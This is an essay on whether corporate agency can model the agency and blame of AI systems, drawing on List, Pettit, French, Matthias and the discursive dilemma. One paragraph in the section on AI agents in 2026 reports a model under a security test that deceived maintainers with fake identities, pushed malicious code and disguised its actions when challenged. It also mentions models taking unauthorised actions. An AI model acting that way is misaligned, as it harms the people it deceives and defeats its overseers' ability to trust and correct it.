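# Corporate Agency as a Model for the Agency and Responsibility of AI Systems

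## The question and the concepts it needs

Corporate agency is the idea that a company can act in its own right, so that saying what the company did means more than saying what its directors, managers and staff did. Courts fine companies, the public blames them, and some philosophers hold that companies sometimes literally deserve it. Since the early 1990s a small group of lawyers and philosophers has asked whether the same reasoning extends to artificial intelligence. If something other than a human being can act and answer for its acts, perhaps a machine can too. The comparison makes it easy to confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether an entity acts at all, whether it can deserve blame, and whether the law should treat it as a person.

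Suppose an electricity company disconnects a household in January, and a man who depends on a home ventilator dies. One office flags every account that is sixty days overdue, and another sends a crew to every flagged address. The company used to check for medical equipment before sending the crew, but the check lapsed in a reorganisation, when each office thought it was the other's job. Nobody at the company chose to cut off this man, or even to cut off people on ventilators.

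Suppose instead that the company has handed its overdue accounts to an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a task through many steps without a human choosing each one. The company has told it to reduce unpaid bills. The agent tries reminders, then payment plans, finds that disconnection works faster, and sends the order. The man dies, and again no human decided on the disconnection.

In the company's case, an investigator could find some carelessness among the staff, though perhaps none serious enough to match a death, and people are inclined to blame the company itself. In the AI agent's case, an investigator would look to the engineers who built the system and the managers who deployed it, but these people may have been careful. Hardly anyone is inclined to blame the software. The corporate model is the suggestion that people who blame the company have less reason than they think to rule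 out blaming the AI system.

### Agents, patients and persons

The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for an intentional agent. It has states that represent how things are, it has states that encode how it would like things to be, and it can act on the two together. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to get some. The conditions don't require flesh or consciousness, so animals, robots and companies are all candidates. The conditions are also easy to meet. Migle Laukyte (2017) points out in *Artificial agents among us* that a thermostat behaves as if it were a rational agent when it registers 15 degrees, has a setting of 25 and turns up the heating. Nobody would give a thermostat rights or hold it responsible on that account.

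Philosophers disagree about what it takes to meet the conditions. For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a thing is an agent if we can predict it well by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. List takes successful prediction only as good evidence of agency, because he thinks an agent must actually have those states. The choice between these views could matter a good deal for AI systems, because their behaviour is much easier to observe than their inner workings.

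A moral agent is an intentional agent that can also judge its options right or wrong and act on those judgments. An ordinary adult is a moral agent, while a dog is only an intentional one. List considers an agent fit to be held responsible if it is a moral agent and also has knowledge (the information needed to assess the options, or reasonable access to it) and control over the choice. Someone whose captors have kept them ignorant of the relevant facts lacks the knowledge, and someone acting under a compulsion lacks the control. In the ventilator case, the AI agent plainly has something like a goal, but it is uncertain whether it could judge that cutting off a sick man is wrong and hold back for that reason.

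A moral patient is a being to which others can owe something for its own sake. A newborn is the usual example, since others can wrong it although it cannot do wrong. *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, by Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues, summarises a similar distinction that the philosopher Jon Garthoff draws within the notion of a person. He separates standing, which is roughly having rights, from liability, which is roughly having obligations. An infant has only standing, while a competent adult has both. Garthoff argues that a company has obligations, because its procedures let it deliberate and act as a group, but no moral standing, because it feels no pleasure or pain. If he is right, a company is a moral agent to which nobody owes anything for its own sake, and no human being is in that position.

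Legal personhood is a separate concept, and having it doesn't show whether an entity can think. The law professor Lawrence Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, adopts an older definition of a legal person as "a subject of legal rights and duties" and describes how widely the law has applied it. Roman temples had rights, and admiralty courts have found ships guilty. In a twentieth-century Indian case, an appeal court appointed a lawyer to represent a family idol in a dispute over its custody. Business corporations are the most familiar example, and their rights and duties differ from those of a human being.

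Companies and AI systems differ most plainly in whether their attitudes supervene on people's attitudes. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. The outcome of an election, for example, supervenes on the ballots together with the counting rule, because it cannot change unless a ballot or the rule does. List thinks that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, given how the group is organised. People build and operate an AI system but are not members of it, and its attitudes do not supervene on anybody's. Its designers and operators could believe and want exactly what they did last month while the system, having processed new data, behaves differently.

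### What "responsible" can mean

To say that someone was responsible for the man's death might mean any of four things.

Saying that someone is responsible for a harm might mean only that they caused it, as a hurricane causes harm without being at fault. It might mean that they deserve blame, which requires the moral agency, knowledge and control just described. It might mean that they have to pay, which the law often separates from fault. Under strict liability, the owner or operator of a dangerous thing compensates the injured even if nobody was negligent. Or it might mean that they had a duty to prevent this sort of harm. A regulator, for example, may have failed in a duty to require a medical check before any disconnection, even if it sent nobody to the house.

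These meanings of responsibility can apply in any combination. The company's shareholders may bear the cost of the compensation though none of them did anything wrong. The clerk who dispatched the crew helped cause the death but may be blameless. People arguing about AI and responsibility often switch between these meanings without saying so. Usually they move from "nobody is to blame" to "nobody will pay", but the second does not follow from the first.

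### The responsibility gap

List adopts, with slight changes, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. There is a gap when (i) a "merely minimal agent", which can act but which we do not treat as a bearer of responsibility, does something; (ii) nobody else is fully responsible for it; and (iii) a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Both versions of the ventilator case fit this definition, provided the people involved were no more than slightly careless. Himmelreich acknowledges that the definition also covers harm done by animals, which few people find troubling, so a gap in this sense is not necessarily a serious problem.

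List's real example, borrowed from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet no one was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster.

The claim that machines open such gaps goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which bases it on the idea of control. On his account, people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, and they control something only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this account well because the manual specifies what the machine will do, which transfers control from the maker to the user. For example, you are responsible if you burn your house down with a working candle,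 but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

Matthias argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. He imagines an elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting and the firm loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the system had altered its own parameters after delivery. The manufacturer also cannot remove all the errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. The building's managers did not order the system to strand anyone. So nobody had enough control to be justly responsible. Since society is not going to give up such machines, it has to live with this gap in responsibility or find a new way to deal with it.

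List answers that unpredictability alone does not excuse makers and operators, but allows that gaps can still occur where everyone took proper care. List says this in passing, without an argument, but the case is not hard to make, and Matthias supplies part of it in a footnote. Matthias concedes there that a manufacturer who sold such elevators without a proper warning might be responsible for selling them, but calls this "a different point". It looks more like the main point, because a company that puts a system to work knowing that it will sometimes go wrong controls whether customers run the risk, even if it does not control which of them suffers. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes the gap look wider than it is, because strict liability exists to make someone pay when nobody is at fault. This leaves a narrower claim about blame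 for a particular harm in cases where everyone took all reasonable care.

A responsibility gap also has to differ from an accident. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, society bears the loss, and no responsibility seems to be missing. If the case of the stranded executive is the same kind of accident, there is no gap there either. The difference has to lie in Himmelreich's first condition, that an agent of some kind performed the action. The gap argument therefore requires AI systems to be at least intentional agents. If they are only complicated tools, the harm they cause is a matter of negligence or bad luck, and we have long-established ways of handling both.

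Someone who accepts that there are responsibility gaps might want to close them by blaming the machine. List warns that this wish is not evidence that the machine is responsible. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, and wanting something to blame would not make the hurricane responsible.

### AI agents in 2026

Matthias was writing about elevators and robot pets, but the systems now in question do much more. Willem Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes an August 2026 report by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models for dangerous capabilities. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When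 someone challenged it, the model altered its earlier activity to look harmless. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed other incidents that summer in which their models took unauthorised and in some cases illegal actions outside the test environment. Fourie observes that nobody has ascribed those actions to any particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests. A system that chooses deception as a means to an assigned goal, and then disguises what it did, meets List's conditions for intentional agency about as clearly as behaviour can show. The incident does not show whether the model can judge deception to be wrong.

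Fourie proposes asking what type of agency is at issue instead of whether such systems are agents. The typology classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Legal agency here means the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A newborn is a legal person but largely lacks legal agency, because it cannot make a contract. The three distinctions yield eight combinations, which Fourie sorts by how widely scholars accept them.

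| Combination | Example | Status according to Fourie |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult who does right or wrong | Conventional |
| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation that sues in its own name | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation blamed for an atrocity | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | Joint authors who answer for a libel | Contested |
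| Collective, moral, non-human | A corporation held morally responsible | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal, or an AI system that is itself liable | Controversial |
| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

The table's labels record how much agreement there is, not who is right. The only non-human agent that everybody accepts is collective and legal. An argument from corporations to an individual AI system that deserves blame therefore has to justify two steps, from collective to individual agency and from legal to moral agency. (A team of AI agents working together would be a non-human collective, but Fourie's examples don't include one.) Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the standard for moral agency, and wants to discuss legal agency before that question is settled.

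In *Agents without Agency*, Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle reject the starting point of all such schemes, the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system. They find this assumption across decades of AI research. On a view like theirs, asking whether a model is an agent may leave out too much of what surrounds the model.

### How the comparison developed

The comparison began in law. Christopher Stone, who asked in 1972 whether trees should have standing in court, raised the case of computers in a footnote. Twenty years later, Solum examined it in full through a thought experiment. A trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit, starts using a program to invest and make payments. The program does so well that people setting up trusts begin to instruct the trustee to follow its advice, and eventually one of them names the program as trustee instead of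 a human. The question is whether the law could allow this. American trust law already lets corporations serve as trustees, so a trustee need not be a human being. Solum recognized that this does not settle the matter, because a corporation has human directors and executives. But an AI system has owners and programmers, and Solum suspected that the difference might be smaller than it looks.

In *Artificial agents*, Laukyte (2014) drew on List and Pettit's philosophical theory of group agency to propose thinking about artificial agents in terms of what they are able to do. Laukyte's 2017 paper went further and argued that artificial agents should have rights similar to those of groups if they meet the conditions on which we grant groups those rights. It also identified the capacity for moral judgment as the hardest condition to meet. A group can get this capacity from its members, but a machine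 has no members. Laukyte replies that robots could learn from watching people behave well, but admits that they might not understand what is right about the behaviour they copy. This admission is significant because List's condition requires an agent to make moral judgments and respond to them, and copying does not meet it.

Laukyte also notes that List and Pettit had seemed to reject the parallel, since their earlier work contrasted a simple robot with the full agency of groups. By 2021 List was defending the parallel, crediting Solum and Laukyte, and had shifted the emphasis from rights to responsibility. The parallel can also count against machines. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List names as opponents, argued in 2019 that neither robots nor collective agents bear moral responsibility.

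### Three uses of the model

People in this debate appeal to corporations in at least three different ways, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

Some use the corporation as a proof of possibility. If even one company deserves blame in its own right, then something need not be human to deserve blame, and anyone who rules out AI systems needs a better reason than that they are machines. The company need not resemble an AI system in any other way. The proof fails if a company's responsibility is only the responsibility of its members.

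Others use the corporate model as a description. They claim that AI systems are organised and motivated in the way companies are, so we can learn about one from what we know about the other. This claim is much harder to support, because it has to account for the fact that people constitute companies but only cause AI systems, and it depends on evidence about how actual systems behave.

The corporation can also serve as a legal template, with devices (separate assets, the capacity to sue and be sued, compulsory insurance) that legislators might adapt for AI systems. The main concerns here are whether injured people receive compensation and whether the firms behind the systems take more or less care. Whether an AI system is a moral agent hardly matters, just as it hardly mattered for the ships and the temples. A legislator could therefore accept the template while denying that any machine is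 ever to blame, and a philosopher could hold that machines may one day deserve blame but still think that making them legal persons would unfairly benefit their manufacturers.

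## Arguments that a corporation is an agent distinct from its members

If "the company" is only a convenient name for its directors and staff, it cannot serve as proof that something other than a human being can deserve blame. Most philosophers who think a company is more than its members start from how companies make decisions. They argue that a company's procedures can produce a decision that nobody can trace to what any one person wanted, or even to what most of the people involved wanted. Their opponents, the individualists, agree that companies have procedures but deny that these make a company an agent.

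### French's internal decision structure

Much of the modern debate goes back to the philosopher Peter French, who argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can have intentions because it has a "corporate internal decision structure". This structure consists of an organisation chart, which sets out the positions in the company and who answers to whom, and recognition rules, which let people tell which decisions are the company's own. Some of these rules concern procedure (for example, that a vote of the executive committee settles whether to build a new plant). Others concern policy, meaning the company's established aims and ways of doing business.

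French's example is Gulf Oil deciding whether to join a uranium cartel. The three executives responsible have many factual reports, contingency plans, legal opinions, and departmental position papers to consider. The junior managers who wrote these papers may have had private motives, but colleagues have since revised and combined their work, so little of those motives remains. The three executives then vote. Because the company's procedure gives their vote authority, it is true both that three people voted and that Gulf Oil made a decision.

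French takes the idea of redescription from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Someone who flips a light switch may also, without knowing it, alert a prowler outside. This is a single event, and it counts as the person's action because they meant to do it under at least one description. French adds that some events are intentional under a description that mentions a company. The procedure shows only that the company decided, so for the act to be intentional it must also carry out the company's policy. If joining the cartel carries out Gulf's established policy, then Gulf joined for its own reasons, and French thinks we can properly explain the act by "a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief".

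Those reasons can differ from every voter's own reasons. French supposes that one of the executives voted yes because he had taken a bribe. He is to blame for taking it, but the bribe explains only his vote and was not Gulf's reason for joining. Whether Gulf is to blame for joining is a separate question, which might have nothing to do with the bribe.

On French's account, the electricity company that cut off power to a man's ventilator disconnected him intentionally, because both offices did what the chart required and the company had a policy of disconnecting overdue customers. But it did not intentionally disconnect a man on a ventilator, because no policy mentioned ventilators once the medical check had lapsed. Anyone who wants to blame the company for the death must therefore blame it for negligence, and French's account of corporate intention doesn't explain what it means for a company,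 as opposed to its staff, to be careless.

French's test also has trouble with companies that ignore their own rules. John Danley objected soon after French's paper that the official structure does not reflect how companies really decide. If a construction firm's written policy forbids bribery but its sales managers bribe officials every month, French's test seems to imply that the firm has never bribed anyone. The test could use the rules people follow instead of the written ones, but then somebody has to judge which habits amount to company policy and which belong only to a few managers.

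French counts companies, but not lynch mobs, as moral persons. In *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood*, Pfeiffer argues that the difference between them is at best one of degree, and that applying French's criterion to a real case takes a further, pragmatic judgment. A defender of corporate agency could accept this, since agency may well come in degrees. The argument is a more serious problem for French's original claim that companies are full moral persons, because it is hard to see how full moral personhood could depend on a judgment about what is useful.

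Patricia Werhane made a different objection to the same claim in *Persons, Rights and Corporations* (1985). She imagined a company, Robotron, run entirely by robots and computers. Robotron has everything that French's decision structure requires, and Werhane concluded that having intentions may be necessary for being a moral person but cannot be sufficient. That seems right, and it does not refute French's account of intention. French later said that a decision structure can draw on the behaviour of machines as well as the acts of people.

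### The indispensability argument

French's argument depends on how we describe events. A more recent argument depends on how social scientists explain them. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, sets it out in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Social scientists cannot explain the behaviour of certain collectives without treating them as intentional agents.
2. If scientists cannot explain an entity's behaviour without attributing some property to it, we have a warrant for thinking that it really has the property, though other considerations could still defeat that warrant.
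3. So we have a warrant, open to defeat, for thinking that these collectives really are intentional agents.

List supports the first premise with examples from economics and international relations. The theory of the firm treats a company as maximising its expected profit given its beliefs about the market, and models of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players with aims and with beliefs about each other. He supports the second premise by comparison with physics, where we believe in certain forces because our best explanations rely on them. He sees no reason to apply a stricter standard to social science.

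The argument is aimed at the philosopher Anthony Quinton's 1975 view that attributing a belief to a group is an indirect way of attributing it to the members. On this view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are. List thinks Quinton may be right about the working class, which has no way of making decisions, but denies that he is right about a company or a court.

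The first premise is the weaker one. List admits that explanations of this sort are somewhat simplistic, and a simplification can be very useful without being indispensable. Suppose a supermarket chain lowers its prices wherever a rival opens nearby, in a hundred towns with a hundred different managers. A true account of what each manager did and why could still leave out why all hundred did the same thing. "The chain wants to keep its market share" does explain that. An individualist will answer that somebody at head office wrote a pricing rule and the managers followed it. This answer is fair if the author of the rule is still there and still wants what the rule achieves, but it is less convincing if she left ten years ago and the rule has been changed a dozen times since, each time by someone who saw only part of it.

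Even if the argument works, how much it establishes depends on the dispute between Dennett and List. List treats successful explanation only as evidence of agency, so a company could be successfully explained as an agent without being one. Interpretivists, who side with Dennett, think that any company we can reliably interpret as an agent is one. Pettit comes close to this view in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, where he holds that companies fit the functional profile of agents and that agency requires nothing more.

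Investigators might find that a company admired for its long-term planning never had a plan, and that its departments made unconnected decisions that happened to fit together for twenty years. On List's view, this discovery could defeat the justification for calling the company a planner. An interpretivist who required only a good fit with past behavior might still call it one. Pettit also requires the company to be disposed to revise its judgments when new evidence comes in and to act on the revised judgments. A company whose decisions fit together only by luck would fail that test. In practice, List's and Pettit's views will usually agree about companies, because investigators can read the minutes and interview the staff.

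Interpretivists also disagree about whether to examine a collective agent's inner workings. Some treat the agent as a black box, arguing that we interpret human beings without examining their brains. *Explaining collective agency* rejects this view and defends a version of interpretivism in which the intentional states of individual members matter to the explanation. This correction is sensible, because auditors and courts spend much effort on establishing who knew what, which would be odd if we could learn everything about a company's agency from its outward behaviour.

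*How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* proposes a narrower test. It holds that a system may in general show itself to be an agent through its dealings with either the impersonal environment or other people, but that in practice only dealings with people can establish that a group is an agent. List's examples from economics would then be weaker evidence, since a firm's response to prices would not be enough without the contracts and commitments it makes.

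### The discursive dilemma

Even if all of this is true, a company might still be only a channel for its members' opinions. Thomas Hobbes held roughly this view in the seventeenth century. As Pettit reads him, Hobbes allowed that a corporate body can speak and act as one, but thought that it borrows its mind from either a single ruler or a majority vote. The objection to this view is that a group that follows the majority on every question will sometimes contradict itself.

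Suppose three directors of a company vote on whether a cracked gas tank poses a serious risk, whether the company can afford to repair it, and whether the company should repair it. All three agree that the company should repair the tank if and only if the risk is serious and the company can afford the repair.

| | The risk is serious | We can afford the repair | We should repair |
|---|---|---|---|
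| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's reasoning is valid. Director B thinks the company cannot afford the repair and Director C thinks the crack is harmless, so both oppose the repair. But there is a majority for each of three views: that the risk is serious, that the company can afford the repair, and that it should not repair the tank. Together, these views contradict the standard that all three directors accept. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts with several judges.

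The board could follow the majority on the repair and leave the tank alone, but then it could not justify the decision to an insurer who had read the minutes. It could instead use the premise-based procedure, voting only on the risk and the money and letting those votes determine whether to repair the tank. The company would then repair the tank even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

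With more premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. List describes a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so all three think the defendant is not liable. Yet a majority accepts each point, so under the premise-based procedure the court finds him liable.

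### The List–Pettit theorem

One might hope that some cleverer way of counting votes would avoid the problem. List and Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no method of a certain natural kind can. Take a group of at least two people, and a set of propositions that includes "p", "q", "p and q", and the negation of each. An aggregation rule takes everybody's judgments on these propositions and returns the group's judgments. List and Pettit considered four conditions on such a rule:

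- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgments that the members might hold, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: if members swap their sets of judgments with one another, the group's judgments stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
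- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are complete (for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation) and consistent.

The theorem is that no aggregation rule satisfies all four.

The directors' votes are nearly enough to prove it. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters counts, and that the same number has the same effect for every proposition. Exactly two directors accept "the risk is serious", two accept "we can afford the repair", and two accept "we should not repair", so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the board contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the board still contradicts itself, because completeness commits it to the view that the risk is not serious, that the company can't afford the repair, and that it should repair the tank anyway.

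The proof also applies to every larger board with an odd number of directors, because adding one director who says yes to everything and one who says no to everything raises each of the three counts by one. On a board with an even number, half the directors might think the risk serious and half not. The rule would then have to treat that proposition and its negation alike, so it could not be both complete and consistent.

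A real group avoids the problem by dropping one of the conditions. A board gives up anonymity if it lets the chair decide everything. It can give up universal domain if its directors think so much alike that problematic combinations of views never arise. It can give up completeness by taking a view only when everyone agrees. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity because it settles the question of the repair without counting votes on it.

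Giving up systematicity is the most interesting of these for corporate agency, because the group's view on a question then need not depend only on its members' views on that question. Suppose that Director A still says yes to everything, but Directors B and C now say no to everything. The votes on the repair are the same as before, one in favour and two against, but under the premise-based procedure the company now leaves the tank alone, whereas before it repaired it. The directors' views on the repair therefore don't determine the company's view on it. Given the procedure, the company's views as a whole still supervene on the members' views as a whole.

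Pettit goes further. He thinks that a group cannot rely on any mechanical rule, so its members have to watch for inconsistencies and correct them. His simplest example is the straw-vote procedure, in which the members check after each vote whether the result fits their earlier decisions, and look for a compromise if it doesn't. He thinks the members thereby form a mind for the group rather than adopt an existing one.

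The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than this. A board that always votes on the premises and deduces the rest will never contradict itself, provided the premises are logically independent, and the deduction is mechanical. Pettit could make a better argument from the fact that real questions don't arrive sorted into premises and conclusions. A company that had to stick to whatever it decided first might stay consistent for decades while doing very foolish things. Its members therefore need to review their decisions for the company to act sensibly, though consistency only sometimes requires this.

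Few companies resemble a board of three equals, and Pettit concedes that a group with a dictator has no mind of its own, because it only expresses the dictator's. So a company whose founder settles every important question may be an agent in a much weaker sense than a company of the same size with working committees. *Group Agency and Egalitarian Corporate Structure* (2026) goes further, using findings from sociology and organisational studies to argue that List and Pettit's theory ties being a good corporate agent to having an egalitarian structure. If so, many actual companies are poor examples of the agents the theory describes.

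### What the theorem leaves open about blame

The theorem concerns consistency and applies equally to a club choosing a picnic site. It doesn't show that a group has attitudes, let alone that it can tell right from wrong. List treats these as further conditions. He thinks companies can meet them, because nothing prevents a company from having procedures for judging its options morally and acting on the result. Whether a given company has such procedures depends on its design. He suggests that the law should require powerful organisations in high-stakes settings to show that they have these procedures before they may operate.

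The dilemma does rule out a simple way of dividing a group's blame among its members, which is to blame those who voted for the harmful decision. In List's court, nobody voted for the verdict. Another standard blames only members whose votes made the difference. If a motion passes by seven votes to two, this standard clears all seven who voted for it, because no single vote made the difference. List thinks a subtler test would count all seven as contributors. Under that test, a member contributes if their vote was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the result.

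An individualist also has a good reply to the court example. Suppose three directors must decide whether to keep a chemical plant running, and each thinks a different safety system has failed. A majority therefore finds each system sound, and the plant stays open and explodes. None of the directors believed the plant was safe, but each could see that the procedure would keep it open and could have said so. It is natural to blame them for keeping quiet, whatever we think about the company. List grants in a footnote that the analysis becomes more complicated if a person can share responsibility for an outcome without having voted for it.

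He accepts that people may be to blame for what they knowingly did in carrying out or authorising a company's decisions, or in designing the organisation. He claims only that these individual shares need not add up to the responsibility of the whole. The dilemma makes that claim easier to believe, since it shows that a group's decision can differ from its members' judgments. But it doesn't follow that nobody is fully responsible for a decision that nobody supported.

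### Conversability

Pettit's argument from agency to blame depends on language. He starts with a small robot on a table with several bottles. Whenever a bottle is lying on its side, the robot moves over and sets it upright. It can fail if the lights are off, if someone shows it a photograph of a fallen bottle, or if the bottle is so close to the edge that the robot knocks it off, but it succeeds in normal conditions. Pettit thinks we can reasonably call it an agent, on much the same conditions as List's. Dogs and companies are agents in the same sense, but neither the robot nor the dog can discuss what it is doing.

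They lack the ability that Pettit calls conversability. A conversable agent is open to challenge by reasons, can answer with reasons, and can commit itself by what it says. Pettit explains this last part by comparing reporting a belief with avowing one. If someone asks whether you believe that a bridge is safe, you normally think about the bridge instead of studying your past behaviour for clues. When you answer, you are avowing a belief and not just reporting one.

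Reporting an intention, avowing it and promising to act on it differ in the excuses they leave you if you fail to act as you said you would. If you only reported the intention, you can say that you misread your own mind, just as you might misread someone else's. If you avowed it, you give up that excuse but can still say that you changed your mind. If you promised, you give up both excuses. Giving up excuses makes it worse for us to break our word, so other people have more reason to believe us and can rely on us.

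Pettit argues that companies do the same through the people they authorise to speak for them. When authorised officers sign a loan agreement, the company has promised to repay. Shareholders can't later claim that the officers got the company's intention wrong, because by signing under the company's rules the officers made repayment the company's intention. Members have a strong motive to honour such commitments, since otherwise nobody would lend to the company.

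Pettit then argues that conversable agents can deserve blame. When we hold people responsible, we address them openly rather than training them as we would a dog. We assume that they understand what others expect of them and can meet those expectations. Anyone with that general ability can fairly be blamed unless something such as ignorance or coercion prevented them from using it at the time. Pettit concludes that companies can deserve blame too, because they face serious choices, can judge them by shared standards, and can act on those judgments.

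Pettit considers a company that tries to escape responsibility by announcing that it cannot make moral judgments. He replies that the announcement defeats itself, because a company would need the concepts of right and wrong to make it. But the announcement shows only that whoever drafted it has those concepts. It does not settle whether the company has them too, which is the individualist's question. A recording could contain the same sentence, and we would not credit the recording with moral concepts.

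Pettit has a much better answer to another excuse a company might give, that it knows right from wrong but has no way of making its staff comply. He replies that a company that can set up the necessary controls already has the capacity to comply, even if it might need some time the first or second time a problem arises. The electricity company had this capacity, because it had once checked for medical equipment and could have restored the check whenever it liked. It could plausibly plead confusion in the week after the reorganisation, but not two winters later.

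This account may also be circular. Three directors will treat an inconsistency in their votes as a problem only if they already think of the votes as expressing one point of view that ought to be coherent. The group therefore seems to need to be an agent before it can carry out the procedure that is supposed to make it one. The best response is probably that the pressure to be consistent can come from outside the board. Lenders, customers and courts treat the company's statements as binding, and they soon object if the board contradicts itself. The directors can respond to that pressure individually, and the company's point of view may form gradually as they do.

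### "As if" intentions and other individualist objections

A familiar objection is that a company is only a "nexus of contracts" between investors, managers, workers and suppliers. A market is also a web of contracts, and nobody takes it literally when a journalist writes that the market thinks bank shares are overvalued. Pettit replies that animals and trees both consist of cells, and the fact that trees are not agents does not show that animals are not. A company, unlike a market, has a structure for making decisions. The reply succeeds against the objection but does not establish that companies are agents, since having the same ingredients as a non-agent does not settle whether something is an agent.

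Manuel Velasquez has made the most sustained case against corporate intention, first in *Why Corporations are not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983) and again twenty years later. In the 1983 paper, he ties responsibility to the origin of an act. People are responsible for what they bring about by moving their own bodies under the direction of their own minds. A company has no body, so its acts are always the movements of other agents, who have minds of their own and could have refused.

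In later work, Velasquez adds that companies don't really have the intentions we attribute to them, only "as if" intentions. The phrase recalls the philosopher John Searle's point that we may call a lawn thirsty without supposing that it wants water. Velasquez holds that some attributions describe a company as behaving as if it had an intention, while others prescribe that people treat it as if it had one. He also maintains that individual members are always causally responsible for whatever a company does.

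Pettit says in a note that Velasquez makes one of the more substantive arguments against him, but that he cannot consider it there. List's work supplies most of a reply. On the point about causes, List agrees that a company can do nothing unless its members do something, but denies that this makes the company's action theirs. A person's muscles and visual cortex contribute to everything the person does, and the person is still the one who does it. List anticipates the objection that employees are agents and muscles are not. He argues that even if an intelligent system took over the work of someone's cerebellum, that person's actions would still belong to the whole person.

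The analogy is helpful but not decisive, because an employee, unlike a cerebellum, can resign. List has another argument that answers Velasquez more directly. He thinks that an agent controls an action when its intention makes the difference to whether the action happens. The electricity company's crew would still have gone to the man's house if another dispatcher had been on duty, but not if the company had had a different policy. The policy therefore explains the disconnection better than the dispatcher's state of mind does. Velasquez is still right that the dispatcher is a cause, but it no longer follows that the company isn't one.

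The claim about "as if" intentions is harder to answer, because it depends on what a real intention is. If a real intention is a state that guides behaviour, adjusts to evidence and fits with the agent's other aims, then a company's policy may qualify, and "as if" is a misleading label. If only a conscious mind can have real intentions, then Velasquez is right about companies as they now are. But the objection then depends entirely on consciousness, and whether responsibility requires consciousness needs a separate argument. The example of the thirsty lawn doesn't provide that argument, because a lawn cannot represent its own dryness and does nothing systematic about it, so it fails even the less demanding definition that companies may meet.

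David Rönnegard, the other critic whom Pettit leaves unanswered, objects that companies lack autonomy. French's theory attributes employees' actions to the company, much as the law attributes an agent's signature to the client. If corporate action is nothing more than this, the company itself has not done anything. List would answer that a company often has real alternatives. If its board discussed a safer course and rejected it, for example, it makes sense to say that the company could have acted otherwise. This answer is convincing when the board reached its decision through the company's own procedures, but much less so when one powerful director got his way, because the freedom then looks like his.

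Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, argues that even if some groups are moral agents, it makes little sense to count the corporation itself among them, and he rejects French's and Pettit's arguments to the contrary. Pettit's own description of companies gives one reason to take this view seriously. A club's actions are the actions of its membership, but no class of people stands in that relation to a corporation. Shareholders invest in it, directors govern it, and managers and workers are its employees. So perhaps the group agent is the board or the management team, and the corporation is the legal instrument it uses.

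Pettit would say that a company's rules link its members into one structure, with different committees responsible for different matters. That is plausible for a company in which many people take part in decisions, but not for a shell company with only one director and a postal address. The law treats both as corporations, so some corporations are surely not group agents.

### The argument from trust

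Tallant and Pouryousefi's *From Trust to Corporate Agency* (2026) offers a new argument for realism about corporate agents, based on ordinary practice. Philosophical theories of trust generally hold that we can trust only moral agents. I can rely on a shelf to hold my books, but if it collapses I am not entitled to feel betrayed. Yet people speak, behave and construct theories as if they trust companies. Tallant and Pouryousefi argue that people thereby treat companies as moral agents, and that our practice can justify a view about what exists. On their account, a corporate agent emerges from an organisation's individuals, rules and internal complexity.

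The argument resembles List's, but it appeals to trust where List appeals to scientific explanation, and its conclusion is stronger. Explaining a firm's prices requires only that the firm has beliefs and goals, whereas trusting the firm, if the theories are right, also requires that it can recognise an obligation and act on it. If the argument works, it therefore also establishes the firm's moral agency, which List has to establish separately.

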